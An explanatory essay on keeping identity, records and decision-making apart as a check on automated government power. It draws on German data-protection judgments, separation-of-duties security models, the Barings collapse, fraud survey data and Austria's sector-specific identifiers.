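# Separating identity, data and decisions as a check on automated power

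## What the three layers are, and why joining them gives power

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, whose tax return is audited, or whose benefit payments stop. To act on a person, the system must identify them, have some record of them, and apply a rule that turns the record into an action. For a long time different offices did these jobs, partly by design and partly because paper files were hard to move. Computers made the jobs easy to combine. Since the 1960s, lawyers, engineers and legislators have argued that governments should often keep them separate, for much the same reason that constitutions keep the people who write laws from judging cases under them.

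### One claimant and three layers

Suppose a benefit office flags a claimant for fraud. She applied for housing support in March and said she had no job. The office suspects she had one.

The identity layer is the part of a system that first establishes who a person is and issues the identifiers institutions use for them. It might be a civil registry that confirms a woman's name and date of birth and gives her a number. If many systems use that number for her, it is a universal identifier. The American Social Security number, which began in the 1930s as a way for employers to report workers' earnings, has nearly become one. The alternative is a sector-specific identifier, a code that differs from one service to the next, so that nobody can match her health file to her tax file by comparing codes.

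The data layer consists of the records about people and the bodies that hold those records. Each body is a custodian, able to grant or refuse access. The benefit office probably has no proof of what the claimant earned, because her employer reported it to someone else. In the United States, employers' quarterly wage figures on nearly every employee go into a Department of Health and Human Services database, which agencies use for child support and public benefits rather than for tax, as Fahey and Castro Fernandez describe in *The Structural Law of Data* (2026).

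The decision layer consists of the rules, models and officials that turn records into an action affecting a person. Here, a rule compares the income she declared with the income on record and flags a gap above some threshold. An official or a program then suspends the payment.

Linking the layers means matching records about the same person that are held in different places, and the claimant's number makes the match easy. Much depends on what the link transmits. If the benefit office sends her number to the wage database and gets back "earnings above the limit in the second quarter", it has learned one fact. But if it gets a standing copy of the whole database, the custodian no longer controls the data layer, even if the organisation chart still shows the two as separate.

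A body that holds only two of the layers is limited in what it can do. With identity and records but no authority to act, it can compile a dossier on a claimant but cannot stop her payment. With records and authority but no identities, it can change the rules for everyone who earns above a certain sum but cannot find her. With identity and authority but no records, it can stop her payment, but it has no information on which to base that decision and no grounds to give a court that asks for them.

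When the layers are separate, an office starts from a claim and asks a question about one person. A body that holds all three can also start from a characteristic, such as having worked for a certain employer or moved house twice last year, list everyone who has it, and stop their payments. It can also use the data for a new purpose without asking anyone. Fahey and Castro Fernandez give the example of data that one agency collects to check eligibility for benefits and another then uses to enforce immigration law. When separate bodies hold the layers, that change requires a request, which somebody can refuse or at least record. A claimant accused of fraud because of a wrong wage figure also loses the protection of an independent custodian with its own copy and no stake in the case, since the same body makes the accusation and keeps the evidence.

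Dividing the layers among three holders gives this protection only to the extent that a holder can refuse a request. There is no protection if all three answer every request automatically. There is also none if they have a common superior, a person or body able to give orders to all of them, who wants the answer badly enough.

### Automation and the officials who could refuse

A crude form of this protection has always existed, because governments needed people to carry out their orders. Suppose a ministry wants to stop 100,000 payments on a dubious pretext. If a caseworker gets through twenty files a day, the job would take a hundred caseworkers ten weeks. If each has a one in a hundred chance of going to a judge, a journalist or a member of parliament, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Three technicians can do the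 same job with a database query, and the probability falls to about 3 percent. Real officials do not decide independently, since fear and loyalty spread through an office, so the gap may well be smaller.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026), by the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, makes the fullest recent version of this argument. It starts from the fact that the president's subordinates have incentives of their own. The law protects them if they refuse to break it, a later administration may prosecute them if they do break it, and their moral and political commitments make some orders hard to accept. AI systems will have none of these incentives by default, and their makers will optimise them to obey. The paper adds that the public learned of the My Lai massacre, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance programs that Edward Snowden exposed because insiders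 spoke up, but agencies will build their software to keep secrets. AI could also act too fast for the courts. A court can halt an unlawful program while officials are still working through the files, but it may have nothing left to halt if the action takes an hour.

Scarce labour also left room for mercy and context, because an agency that cannot pursue every violation has to choose which ones to pursue. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Rozenshtein gives the example of a system that identifies every visa overstay in the country and issues an enforcement action for each. Legislators often wrote harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore small cases, so full enforcement is harsher than they intended. To show how much labour AI can save, Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, a US military program for analysing video, in which 20 people with AI replicate work that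 once took 2,000. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the point to police and armies, since a government that depends on their members cannot antagonise them too far.

Keeping a human in the process does not necessarily preserve the check. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey study, asked people to imagine a hypothetical but plausible benefits system in which a supervisor must officially approve every decision but, after staff cuts, the remaining officers approve most of them with little scrutiny. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes a real automated system that raised debts against welfare recipients. The debts were presumed correct, so poor people had to disprove them. The paper argues that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints long before a Royal Commission intervened. Nobody can test that counterfactual, but clerks who answer the telephone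 plausibly learn of problems that an automated system does not detect. The paper disagrees with O'Keefe and colleagues about who gains power, because it expects control to drift from the ruler to the administrative machinery, but on both accounts the official in the middle loses the power to object.

The best reply is that this official was never very reliable. An unelected caseworker who can refuse an unlawful order can also refuse a lawful one, lose a file, or treat two identical claimants differently because one of them was rude. Rozenshtein grants that algorithmic policy could turn out more consistent, accurate and just than millions of fallible officials, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that reasonable people disagree about how much bureaucratic friction is worth keeping. Outside oversight might also improve. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that courts and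 Congress could ask their own AI systems about an agency's decision, and so cheaply get the expertise they have always lacked.

This objection is serious, and it seems right about consistency. A claimant is better off when software applies a fair rule evenly than when a moody clerk applies the same rule. But applying a rule accurately doesn't stop somebody from changing it or applying it to new people. Outside review helps with that only if the reviewer can see the records and steps in before the money stops. So the objection is much stronger against relying on the scruples of individual clerks than against requiring the ministry to get the agreement of another institution with its own records and legal duties.

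### The National Data Center

The United States argued early on about whether to give up that kind of institutional division. In 1965 a group of social scientists recommended that the federal government build a national data center that would store the statistical agencies' data and make it available to researchers. According to Kraus's *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (2013), the proposal came then because computers had made work on large data sets affordable and the government needed evidence for its growing social programs. The researchers wanted microdata, the individual records behind the published totals. They were also tired of dealing with separate data banks, which *How “Archive” Became a Verb* in Issues in Science and Technology calls a patchwork quilt.

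None of them proposed to make decisions about individuals. But a researcher who wants to know how schooling affects earnings must match each person's school record to the same person's wage record, and that takes an identifier. Carl Kaysen, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, told a Senate subcommittee in 1967 that the center would bring the agencies' data into "a single consistent body" and would have to identify respondents in some way, probably by Social Security number. The plan therefore joined the data layer to the identity layer. Once those layers are joined, any agency that gains access can use them to make decisions about people.

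A House committee took testimony on the plan on 26–28 July 1966, according to *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020), a blog post on the hearings. The Atlantic's November 1967 cover illustrated the subject with an evil Uncle Sam producing data readouts in a dark control room. The law professor Arthur Miller, who wrote the article, worried about abuse but even more about mistakes, according to Government Executive's *When the Government Wanted a Database of Everyone's IQ* (2014). The criticism ended the proposal. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia traces the Privacy Act of 1974 to this episode.

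The victory was limited because Congress had only refused to pay for one central store. The records and the number that ties them together still existed, and the records could be linked without being moved to one place. *When the State Chooses Not to See* (Bassney and Clemens, 2023) attributes the American state's lack of a central, integrated system of data collection to the plan's defeat, and argues that this absence left a gap for others to fill. Federal agencies kept their own databases and went on enlarging them. Fahey and Castro Fernandez note that agencies now also buy personal data from commercial brokers, with little or no administrative process.

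### The German judgments

Germany's highest court has ruled on the links between the layers. The 1983 Census Act provided for a count of people, jobs, dwellings and workplaces. It set off a mass protest and more than a thousand constitutional complaints, as Albers recounts in *Zensus Digitalisierung und Pfadänderungen im Datenschutz* (2024). In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the census but struck down a set of provisions on passing the answers on.

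One of them allowed municipalities to compare census answers with their civil registers and correct the registers. In the terms used here, that would have moved records from a statistical data layer into the identity layer, from which they could pass to any office that makes decisions. The legislature had forbidden the use of the information against the person who gave it, but the court found this ban inadequate because registration offices pass their data to other authorities. Those authorities cannot tell that an address came from the census, so they cannot know that the ban applies.

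This rested on a new right, which the court named informational self-determination, that lets individuals decide, in principle, how their personal data are disclosed and used. The court reasoned that harm can begin before anybody takes a decision. People who suspect that the authorities will record their presence at a demonstration may stay at home. Identity and records together can therefore exert some pressure without a decision, so the earlier picture of a harmless dossier needs correcting. The court also reasoned that a record's sensitivity depends on what its holder can link it to, so it refused to regard any data as insignificant. It accepted that the census answers could not yield personality profiles, but said it would have judged differently if a uniform system of personal identifiers had made it possible to link them to other authorities' files.

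The judgment also required separation inside the census. Names and addresses had to stay apart from the answers, and the statistical offices had to delete these identifiers as early as possible. Many municipalities had no separate statistics office, and the judges called it indispensable to separate municipal statistics from other municipal work. They called this idea *informationelle Gewaltenteilung*, the informational separation of powers. The next census law took up the demand. According to *Volkszählung 87 Datenschutz bei der Volkszählung*, municipalities could receive individual records, without names and addresses, only where state law separated the office that handled statistics from the rest of the administration.

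The phrase grew into a doctrine, and one of its plainest statements comes from a critic, Hans Peter Bull, who was Germany's first federal data protection commissioner. In *Die Numerierung der Bürger* (2020), Bull describes the doctrine as holding that each public body should reach only the information it needs for its task, and that total control over people is impossible as long as the information is spread over many holders. He objects that officials in a working constitutional state seldom obtain data that is none of their business, and that the authorities investigate and punish it when they do. He also argues that no arrangement can guard against a future authoritarian government, because governments hostile to law soon make the tools they need. He thinks it close to absurd to organise a stable state as though it were a dictatorship, and warns that too much precaution in normal times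 makes the law harder to enforce.

Bull has a point about costs, and he doesn't favor joined registers either. He thinks a perfected administration would endanger freedom even if nobody intended surveillance. But his first argument holds, as he says himself, only while misconduct stays with individuals below the leadership, and the doctrine exists for cases where the leadership is involved. His second argument depends on how long "soon" is. A government that inherits registers with a common number needs only an order to join them, while one that inherits incompatible files must first match millions of people by name and birthday, which takes staff and time and is hard to hide. Separation of this kind would slow such a government but not stop it, and the value of the delay depends on whether courts, voters or a press are still around to use it.

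In 2013 the same court applied the idea to a counter-terrorism database shared by the police and the intelligence services. German law lets intelligence services watch people in secret, under fairly loose rules, but confines them to gathering information. The police can detain people and search homes, but they work mostly in the open and under detailed legal conditions. If data flowed freely between them, secret surveillance would be joined to police powers, and the result would be a secret police, which German law does not provide for. The court therefore derived a principle of separation of information, under which the two may generally not exchange data, and a transfer for use in police operations must serve a particularly important public interest. The judges accepted the database largely because it worked as an index. Outside emergencies, an officer could learn that another agency had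 a file on a suspect, but had to request the contents under the ordinary rules.

The court has since developed a general test for data that the authorities obtained by intrusive means. Under this test of hypothetical re-collection, a law may allow a transfer only if the new purpose is important enough to have justified collecting the data by the same means (Bäcker, *Secondary Use of Government Information in Germany*, 2025). This prevents an authority from getting from another authority what it could not lawfully collect itself. For example, a benefit office may not tap a claimant's telephone to find out whether she has a job, so the police may not send it a transcript for that purpose either.

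Practice is looser than the doctrine suggests. Bäcker, who represents plaintiffs in several of these disputes, describes a central register of foreign nationals with about 26 million records, open at least in part to more than 16,000 authorities and 150,000 individual users. In October 2024 the court ruled that the police may not store data for future use merely because someone once faced a charge. It did not rule on what the police may do with data they already hold. Bäcker regrets this because the statute covers storage and use in the same provisions, and officers need no further justification to analyse stored data in all kinds of ways.

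### Data as an instrument of power

The German cases start from the rights of the person whose data is held. Fahey and Castro Fernandez, a constitutional lawyer and a computer scientist, think that rights alone are not enough protection. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits how the government may search for information, but not what it does with data it obtained lawfully. In their example, a small group of volunteers gives the state extremely detailed information about their own behaviour. Nobody has violated the volunteers' rights, yet the state has learned a great deal about everyone who resembles them, and no individual is in a position to object.

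Fahey and Castro Fernandez instead treat data as an instrument of power, like money, land, weapons and troops. A government uses these instruments to do what it has the legal authority to do. Unlike legal authority alone, an instrument can accumulate, change hands, combine with other instruments and go missing. Money gets particular attention in the US Constitution, where twelve clauses address it directly. Fahey and Castro Fernandez identify five kinds of control in how money is treated and look for counterparts in how data is treated.

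| Control | Money | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Agencies may not spend until Congress appropriates | Agencies gather and use data unless a statute or a right forbids it |
| Who allocates it | Generalists, who weigh one use against another | Specialists, including IT and procurement officials deep inside agencies |
| Who looks after it | The Treasury | Each agency for itself |
| How it moves | Under tight central rules | Through deals between individual agencies |
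| Public account | A continuing account of revenue and spending | Partial notices and no general inventory |

Federal records about individuals illustrate the last row. Since 2000, federal agencies have published more than 6,200 notices of new or altered systems of these records. Yet nobody can say what the government holds overall, and much of policing and intelligence is exempt from the duty to publish such notices.

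Fahey and Castro Fernandez argue that voters need control over the data a government holds as well as over what it does, even though other tools, such as trucks, need no constitutional rules. Congress already controls trucks, they say, because it controls the money that buys them. That control does not extend to data, because the government collects most of it from people at little cost, and a new use of old data may never appear in a budget. They also argue that a large stock of data, like a standing army, changes which policies officials consider possible. The first argument is stronger because anyone can check it against a budget.

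The comparison with money is awkward for anyone who wants the layers kept separate, because Fahey and Castro Fernandez consider it a defect that data is scattered among agencies with no central steward, while under the German doctrine that scattering is the protection. But the two positions are fairly close. The Treasury holds the government's money, but the power to appropriate it lies elsewhere. A central custodian of records could be safe on the same terms, if it had no say over their use and could release them only on another body's authority. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House office, sought access to the Treasury's payments database, and Fahey and Castro Fernandez read the episode as an attempt to use control of a data system to obstruct spending that Congress had ordered. Even for money, then, the division depends on who can access the computer system.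 Fahey and Castro Fernandez therefore propose technical as well as legal controls, including data escrow, a shared system that would regulate agencies' access to one another's records.

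## How separation of duties works in security and accounting

Businesses have long used what accountants call separation of duties, the rule that no single person or body can complete a sensitive operation alone. A clerk who orders goods, confirms their arrival and pays the supplier can invent a supplier and pay himself. If three people do those jobs, the clerk has to recruit or fool the other two. In the 1970s and 1980s computer scientists restated the rule precisely enough for a machine to enforce it. The rule works well against a dishonest clerk but much less well against somebody who can give orders to everyone involved, which is the main danger when the organisation is a government.

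### Keys, steps and roles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing the parts of a computer system that control access to data. One of them, separation of privilege, says that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people or organisations can hold the keys. When they do, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, as do nuclear weapons that fire only when two people both give the correct command.

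Another of the principles, least privilege, gives each user and program only the access that the job requires. This can protect the people in the records, as the paper's airline example shows. A reservation agent can make or cancel a booking for a passenger whose name he can supply. The airline may not want him to be able to print the whole list of bookings, so that a police request for the list needs approval from the right level of management.

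Most office work involves several steps. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a security model for such work. Military computer security was mainly about who could read secrets, but they argued that businesses care more about whether their records are correct. In their model, employees can change important data only through approved programs, and the computer keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. Different people must carry out the steps of a transaction. For a purchase, one person authorises the order, a second records the delivery, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises payment. A false delivery then gets into the books only if the person who records deliveries is careless or involved in the fraud. The model also bars anyone who certifies a program as correct from running it. In a benefit office,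 for example, the official who approves the formula for flagging claimants could not also run it.

Large organisations usually attach permissions to roles, such as payment officer, and then assign people to the roles. This is role-based access control, and it allows a compact statement of the rule. Take a set R of conflicting roles and a number n of at least 2. Static separation of duties requires that no user hold n or more roles in R:

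|roles(u) ∩ R| < n, for every user u

Suppose a benefit office lists four conflicting roles: registering claimants, editing earnings records, flagging cases and suspending payments. Each person can hold at most n − 1 of them. If n is 2, each person can hold only one role, so the office needs at least four people. If n is 3, each person can hold two, so two people can cover all four. In general, covering all |R| roles takes at least |R|/(n − 1) people, rounded up. The choice of n therefore also sets the minimum number of people who would have to collude to abuse the whole process.

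Small offices can't always spare four people. Dynamic separation of duties lets one person hold conflicting roles but not exercise them together. The simplest form stops a user from activating both roles in the same session, which does little good if she can log out and log in again under the other role. A stronger form depends on what the user has already done. She may flag some cases and suspend payments in others, but she can never suspend a payment in a case she flagged. Nash and Poland describe a dynamic commercial policy that mechanisms built to the US Defense Department's security criteria could not enforce on their own.

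These rules apply to user accounts, so they fail if one person has two accounts or two people share a password. They also fail if someone can reassign the roles. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of finding out whether a user called O'Hara can access file X. One has to check whether he has access now, then whether he can change the list of people who have access, then whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. In a government, this search goes up through administrators and agency heads to whoever can dismiss them.

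The US government's current version of the rule is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The control requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to set access permissions that support the separation. NIST adds that staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions, and that organisations should look at all their systems together, because one person may hold conflicting duties in different systems. An August 2025 update to the catalogue left the control unchanged.

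NIST describes AC-5 as reducing the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", so the control offers no protection once people collude. It also lets each organisation write its own list of conflicting duties. An agency can therefore satisfy AC-5 while one team both matches records and stops payments, as long as the agency never lists those duties as conflicting.

### Limits on what one person knows

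Separation can also restrict what a person knows. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a rule from finance under which an analyst who has seen one company's confidential plans may not advise its competitor. The model puts each company's files into a dataset and groups the datasets of competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class. A new analyst can open any dataset. Once she opens Oil Company A's, the system denies her Oil Company B's, though she can still open a bank's. She can therefore open at most one dataset in each class. This is like the static rule with n = 2, except that her own first choice determines which dataset she gets.

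A government could use the same rule to keep the identity layer apart from the data layer. An official who had handled the key that turns codes into names could never open the coded health files, even after moving to another post. To enforce this, the system would have to record what each official had accessed. Brewer and Nash give the case of a manager who wants one user to take over files from a colleague who has fallen ill. The system can't safely allow this without a record of what that user has already read, which an ordinary list of permissions doesn't contain.

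Information can also cross the wall indirectly. Suppose one analyst can read the files of Oil Company A and a bank, and another can read those of Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first analyst copies oil data into the bank's file, the second can read it there, even though both have opened only the files the rule allows them. To prevent this, Brewer and Nash let people write to a dataset only if they cannot read undisguised data from any other. Government departments that share a case-management system face the same problem, because two custodians can each refuse every direct request for records and still leak them through a file they both use.

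In this model, data can circulate freely once the company's identity has been removed. Brewer and Nash assume that nobody can then work out which company the data describes, and say that disguising it this well has been possible in practice. The assumption is riskier for records of individual people, who may be recognisable from a few facts.

The wall also means that a firm with five competing car makers as clients needs at least five analysts. If all five have also chosen to work on Oil Company A, none of them can work on Oil Company B, and the firm has to hire a sixth.

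### Collusion and the common superior

Collusion is cooperation among separated parties that defeats the separation. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how much the protection depends on the parties' independence.

Suppose an improper request needs the agreement of k holders, and each complies with probability p, independently of the others. The request then succeeds with probability pᵏ. If p is 0.2, it succeeds 20 percent of the time with one holder and 0.8 percent of the time with three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

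The holders may also share a superior. With probability c, the superior orders all of them to comply, and they do. Otherwise they decide for themselves as before. The probability that the request succeeds is then c + (1 − c)pᵏ. If c is 0.1, this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.1072, or 10.7 percent, about thirteen times the 0.8 percent without a common superior.

| Holders (k) | No common superior | Common superior with c = 0.1 |
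|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.03% |

The figure in the last column never falls below c, however many holders there are, and going from three holders to five barely changes it. Halving c to 0.05 with three holders lowers it to 5.8 percent. If the superior can command only two of the three, and the third still decides freely, the probability is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.008, or 2.7 percent. A designer would therefore gain much more by making one holder hard to command than by adding a fourth and a fifth who take orders from the same person.

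Holders can also fail together even if nobody orders them to. Suppose each complies with probability 0.1 in ordinary times and 0.6 in a crisis, and a fifth of the requests come during a crisis. Each holder's average probability of complying is still 0.2, but all three comply 4.4 percent of the time, more than five times as often as in the first calculation. Shared fear or loyalty to the same party could cause this, as could a shared model if the holders were AI agents.

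The common superior may be a technician rather than a boss. If three agencies keep separate files on one computing platform, an administrator with full rights over the platform can open all of them. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend minimising the mechanisms that all users share and depend on, since every shared mechanism is a possible path for information between users.

The model leaves out what happens after a refusal. If a refusal has no consequences, the requester can try again. If each attempt has a 0.8 percent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 55 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A custodian who refuses an improper request therefore also needs to report it.

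Separation makes an improper order more likely to be detected, because every holder could report it. If each of three holders has a 30 percent chance of reporting the order, and they decide independently, at least one of them reports it 66 percent of the time. With five holders the figure is 83 percent. Extra holders may therefore be worth having as a check on a common superior, even though they do little to stop him on any given occasion. A superior who expects a report may also decide not to give the order, which lowers c.

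But a report needs evidence. Saltzer and Schroeder compare a system that records break-ins without preventing them to a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get in, but the damage will be obvious. They thought computers were poorly suited to this approach, because an intrusion usually causes no physical damage and a clever attacker can erase the traces. That risk is a good reason for NIST's advice that the people who control access should not also run the audit functions.

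### Barings Bank

Barings was Britain's oldest merchant bank when it collapsed in February 1995. Nick Leeson had joined its futures subsidiary in Singapore in 1992 as general manager and head trader. He was authorised to conduct arbitrage between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which the bank regarded as low-risk because it did not involve betting on which way prices would move. He also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for the trades. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the official British inquiry, holding both roles let him make unauthorised trades, change the records of them and hide the losses in secret accounts.

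Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, gave Parliament the figures (Hansard, 1995). The hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and stood at £827 million after the collapse. Closing Leeson's remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. The whole group had recorded capital of about £350 million.

The usual and sound lesson from Barings is that a trader should not keep the records of his own trades. But Barings also nominally had a second check, because most of the money for Leeson's losses came from its London office, which could have refused to send it. Clarke told Parliament that London sent the money without independently checking the requests or trying to match them to known trades. Managers believed they were lending it to clients, but they did not ask why they had apparently lent more than £300 million against about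 £31 million of collateral. The bank's credit committee never formally reviewed the loans. In the terms of the model, London was a second holder whose p was close to 1.

In August 1994 Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office and recommended that Leeson give up the back office, but the bank did not carry this out. The outside auditor in Singapore, Coopers and Lybrand, called the subsidiary's controls satisfactory. About three quarters of the £827 million loss came after the end of 1994, and the Reserve Bank of Australia thinks Barings might have survived if somebody had discovered the position by then. Failing to separate trading from the back office was therefore probably very expensive. But the inquiry could not establish whether Leeson had acted alone, and if he had help inside the back office, giving it a new head might have achieved less.

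### Losses and the number of colluders

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has published surveys of its members' cases since 1996. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for, which makes it a better guide than one bank to how much collusion usually costs.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Middle half of losses |
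|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1,600,000 |

The median loss with three or more perpetrators is almost six times the loss with one. ACFE suggests that people who work together can get past controls more easily, which fits the theory behind separation of duties. But a large fraud may need more people, and a bribe takes two people whatever the controls are. The ranges also overlap, since a quarter of lone fraudsters caused losses of $250,000 or more, while a quarter of groups of three or more caused $65,000 or less.

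The sample is not random. ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and it could use only 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The data therefore include few small frauds, and no undiscovered frauds or attempts that a second signature stopped. The figures can show that collusive frauds tend to be larger among the cases that investigators see, but they don't measure how often separation prevents fraud.

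Owners and executives were responsible for 16 percent of the fraud cases, with a median loss of $475,000, against $50,000 for ordinary employees. Their frauds typically lasted 23 months before detection, compared with 8 months for employees. These differences look like the effect of a common superior, but executives also have access to more money. Investigators named the override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19 percent of all cases, and the share was about the same at every rank. A lack of controls was more common, at 33 percent.

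The survey also supports the idea that the people who hold separate duties act as witnesses. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

### From a firm to a state

Much of this carries over to government. A ministry can separate the staff who maintain records from those who stop payments, enforce the static rule in software, and give the access logs to someone other than the system's administrators. These measures should work about as well in a ministry as in a bank against an official who looks up a neighbour or sells addresses.

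Separation of duties serves a different purpose when it is meant to limit a government. A firm's owners, who are at the top of the organisation, adopt it to protect themselves from their employees, so they want the rule to hold. In a state, the rule has to restrain the people at the top, who may also have the power to change it. The closest parallel inside a firm is fraud by an owner or executive, and in ACFE's data those frauds cost the most and last the longest.

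A firm also has outside auditors, owners and courts above it. When Barings failed, administrators took control, an official inquiry published its findings, the Dutch bank ING bought the business, and the responsible managers lost their jobs. Leeson was in prison awaiting extradition when Clarke spoke. None of the people who did this took orders from Barings. They had done little to prevent the collapse, since the outside auditor approved the controls and the Bank of England relied on the management's explanations, but Barings could not stop them from finding out what had happened.

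A government has courts, a legislature and usually an audit office. Whether they can do the same job depends on whether the leadership can dismiss their members, cut their budgets or ignore their rulings. Two ministries under one cabinet are much weaker protection, and so are two Chinese agencies that answer to the same party leadership. They can catch each other's dishonest clerks, but both must obey orders from the leadership they share. The calculation with three holders suggests that a state needs at least one custodian whose agreement is necessary and whom the leadership cannot command, but the others need not be independent.

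Accountants have another advantage over data custodians, because when money is stolen, the books eventually fail to match the cash. Leeson could falsify his own records, but the exchanges still demanded real payments, and his growing requests for funds gave London a chance to catch him. Someone who copies a register of benefit claimants leaves the original in place, so there is no discrepancy to find. Detection therefore depends on the access log rather than on reconciling the books, and the log's custodian also needs to be someone the leadership cannot command.

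## Separating who can identify a person

A copied register becomes much more useful once its holder can match it with other registers. A universal identifier makes matching easy, while sector-specific identifiers stop most casual linking. But the body that computes the sector codes can usually link all of them.

### One number in every file

Suppose the tax office, the health service and the police all file the benefit claimant under the number 4820193756. Anyone who has the files can join them with a few lines of code. The computer indexes the tax file by number, then reads through the health file and looks up each number in that index. With ten million people in each file, this takes roughly twenty million steps, which a laptop can finish in minutes. Nobody has to judge whether two records describe the same woman, even if she has married and changed her name, because both records carry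 the same number.

*The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (Palakodety, 2025) calls numbers such as the American Social Security number and India's Aadhaar "universal join keys". It argues that AI has made them more dangerous, because software can now extract them from scanned forms and leaked documents, and language models can memorise them during training. Extraction is the more worrying risk, because a leaked file can contain a million numbers, while a model might have memorised only a few of them.

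The alternative starts with a secret key K, which only an identity authority holds. For each person and each sector, the authority computes

code = HMAC(K, person's number ‖ sector)

HMAC is a standard keyed hash, a function that turns its inputs into a string of fixed length, and the sign ‖ joins two inputs end to end. The same key, person and sector always give the same code, so the tax office can recognise the claimant every year. A different sector gives a code with no visible relation to the first, and nobody can run the function backwards. Her codes might look like this, with invented and shortened values:

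| Office | Universal identifier | Sector-specific identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | 4820193756 | 7f3a91c8 |
| Health | 4820193756 | c20e5b47 |
| Police | 4820193756 | 19d4e6a2 |

Someone who steals both the tax and health files can no longer link them through a shared identifier, but can still match records that contain a person's name and date of birth.

Agencies can still exchange data lawfully, but only through the authority. Suppose the police have a warrant for the claimant's tax return. They send the authority the warrant and their code for the claimant, 19d4e6a2. The authority can't reverse the code, but it can recompute the police code of everyone in the population register until one matches. At a billion hashes a second, that takes about a hundredth of a second for ten million people. The authority then gives the tax office the claimant's tax code, 7f3a91c8, and the tax office sends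 the return. The police never see that code, so they have to go back to the authority for the next request.

The hash needs the key because a person's number would be easy to recover if it were hashed with only the name of the sector. A ten-digit number has ten billion possible values, and a computer that tries a billion a second gets through them in ten seconds. Since the sector's name isn't secret, a thief could work out the number behind every code in the tax file, do the same for the health file in another ten seconds, and join the two. If the hash includes a random 128-bit key, the thief also has to guess the key, which would take about 10²² years at the same speed.

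The key holder, however, can compute everyone's code in every sector and keep the results in one table. So can anyone who steals the key or can give the key holder orders. Recovering from a leak is slow because a new key changes every code in every office.

### Austria and the holder of the key

Austria has used sector-specific identifiers across its administration since its E-Government Act of 2004. Every resident has a twelve-digit number in the central register of residents. An authority encrypts this number with a secret key to produce a source number, then hashes the source number together with an abbreviation for the sector. Each office stores only the resulting code for its own sector. Private companies can get codes too, made with the company's registration number in place of the sector abbreviation.

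Only the first of these two steps uses the secret key. The second is an ordinary hash, so anyone who has a person's source number can compute all of that person's codes. Austrian law therefore forbids offices from storing the source number.

The law also lets an office ask for a person's code in another sector when it needs to refer to records there. The office gets the code encrypted, and only the office receiving the file can decrypt it. A health agency can thus send the tax office a file labelled with the person's encrypted tax-sector code, and the tax office can identify the person without the health agency learning the code.

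Austria has used the same mechanism to link records on a large scale. Statistics Austria compiled the 2011 census from administrative registers, so residents no longer had to fill in questionnaires. The register holders supplied their records with codes for the statistics sector, so the statisticians did not need a number that other offices used. But the census showed that the system can join a whole population's records whenever the law allows it. Austria has about nine million residents and a few dozen sectors, so a complete table of codes needs a few hundred million hashes, which would take less than a second to compute at the speed assumed above.

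It therefore matters who holds the key. Austria's data protection authority, which is independent of the government, held it until the end of 2018, when the task passed to a ministry. The codes look the same as before, and a thief with two stolen files is no better able to link them. But a government that wanted to link the sectors would once have needed the agreement of a body it could not instruct, and now it could order one of its own departments to do it. The Interior Ministry, which is responsible for the police, also runs the register of residents from which all the codes derive.

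Cryptographers can split a key so that, for example, at least three of five institutions must take part in each computation. A single institution then can't build the table alone. But officials in several places have to guard, renew and sometimes recover their shares of the key, and lawful requests stall when too few of them respond. The split also protects less than it seems to if the government appoints the heads of all five institutions.

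Palakodety's own design needs no key holder. Each person generates a private set of identifiers and repeatedly hashes it into one short value. She registers only this value with a coordinator, which publishes a list of valid values. When an office asks for an identifier, she gives it one from her set along with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets the office verify that the identifier belongs to someone on the list without learning who. The coordinator never sees the identifiers, so it can't link them.

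The paper offers this design as a sketch. It suggests that people could ease the transition by deriving their new identifiers from their existing national numbers. Unless they mix in another secret, an attacker can try every national number in ten seconds, just as with the unkeyed hash. The design also prevents lawful as well as unlawful linking of records. A benefit office could not compare a claimant's declared income with her wage record without her help, which she has no reason to give if she is hiding a job.

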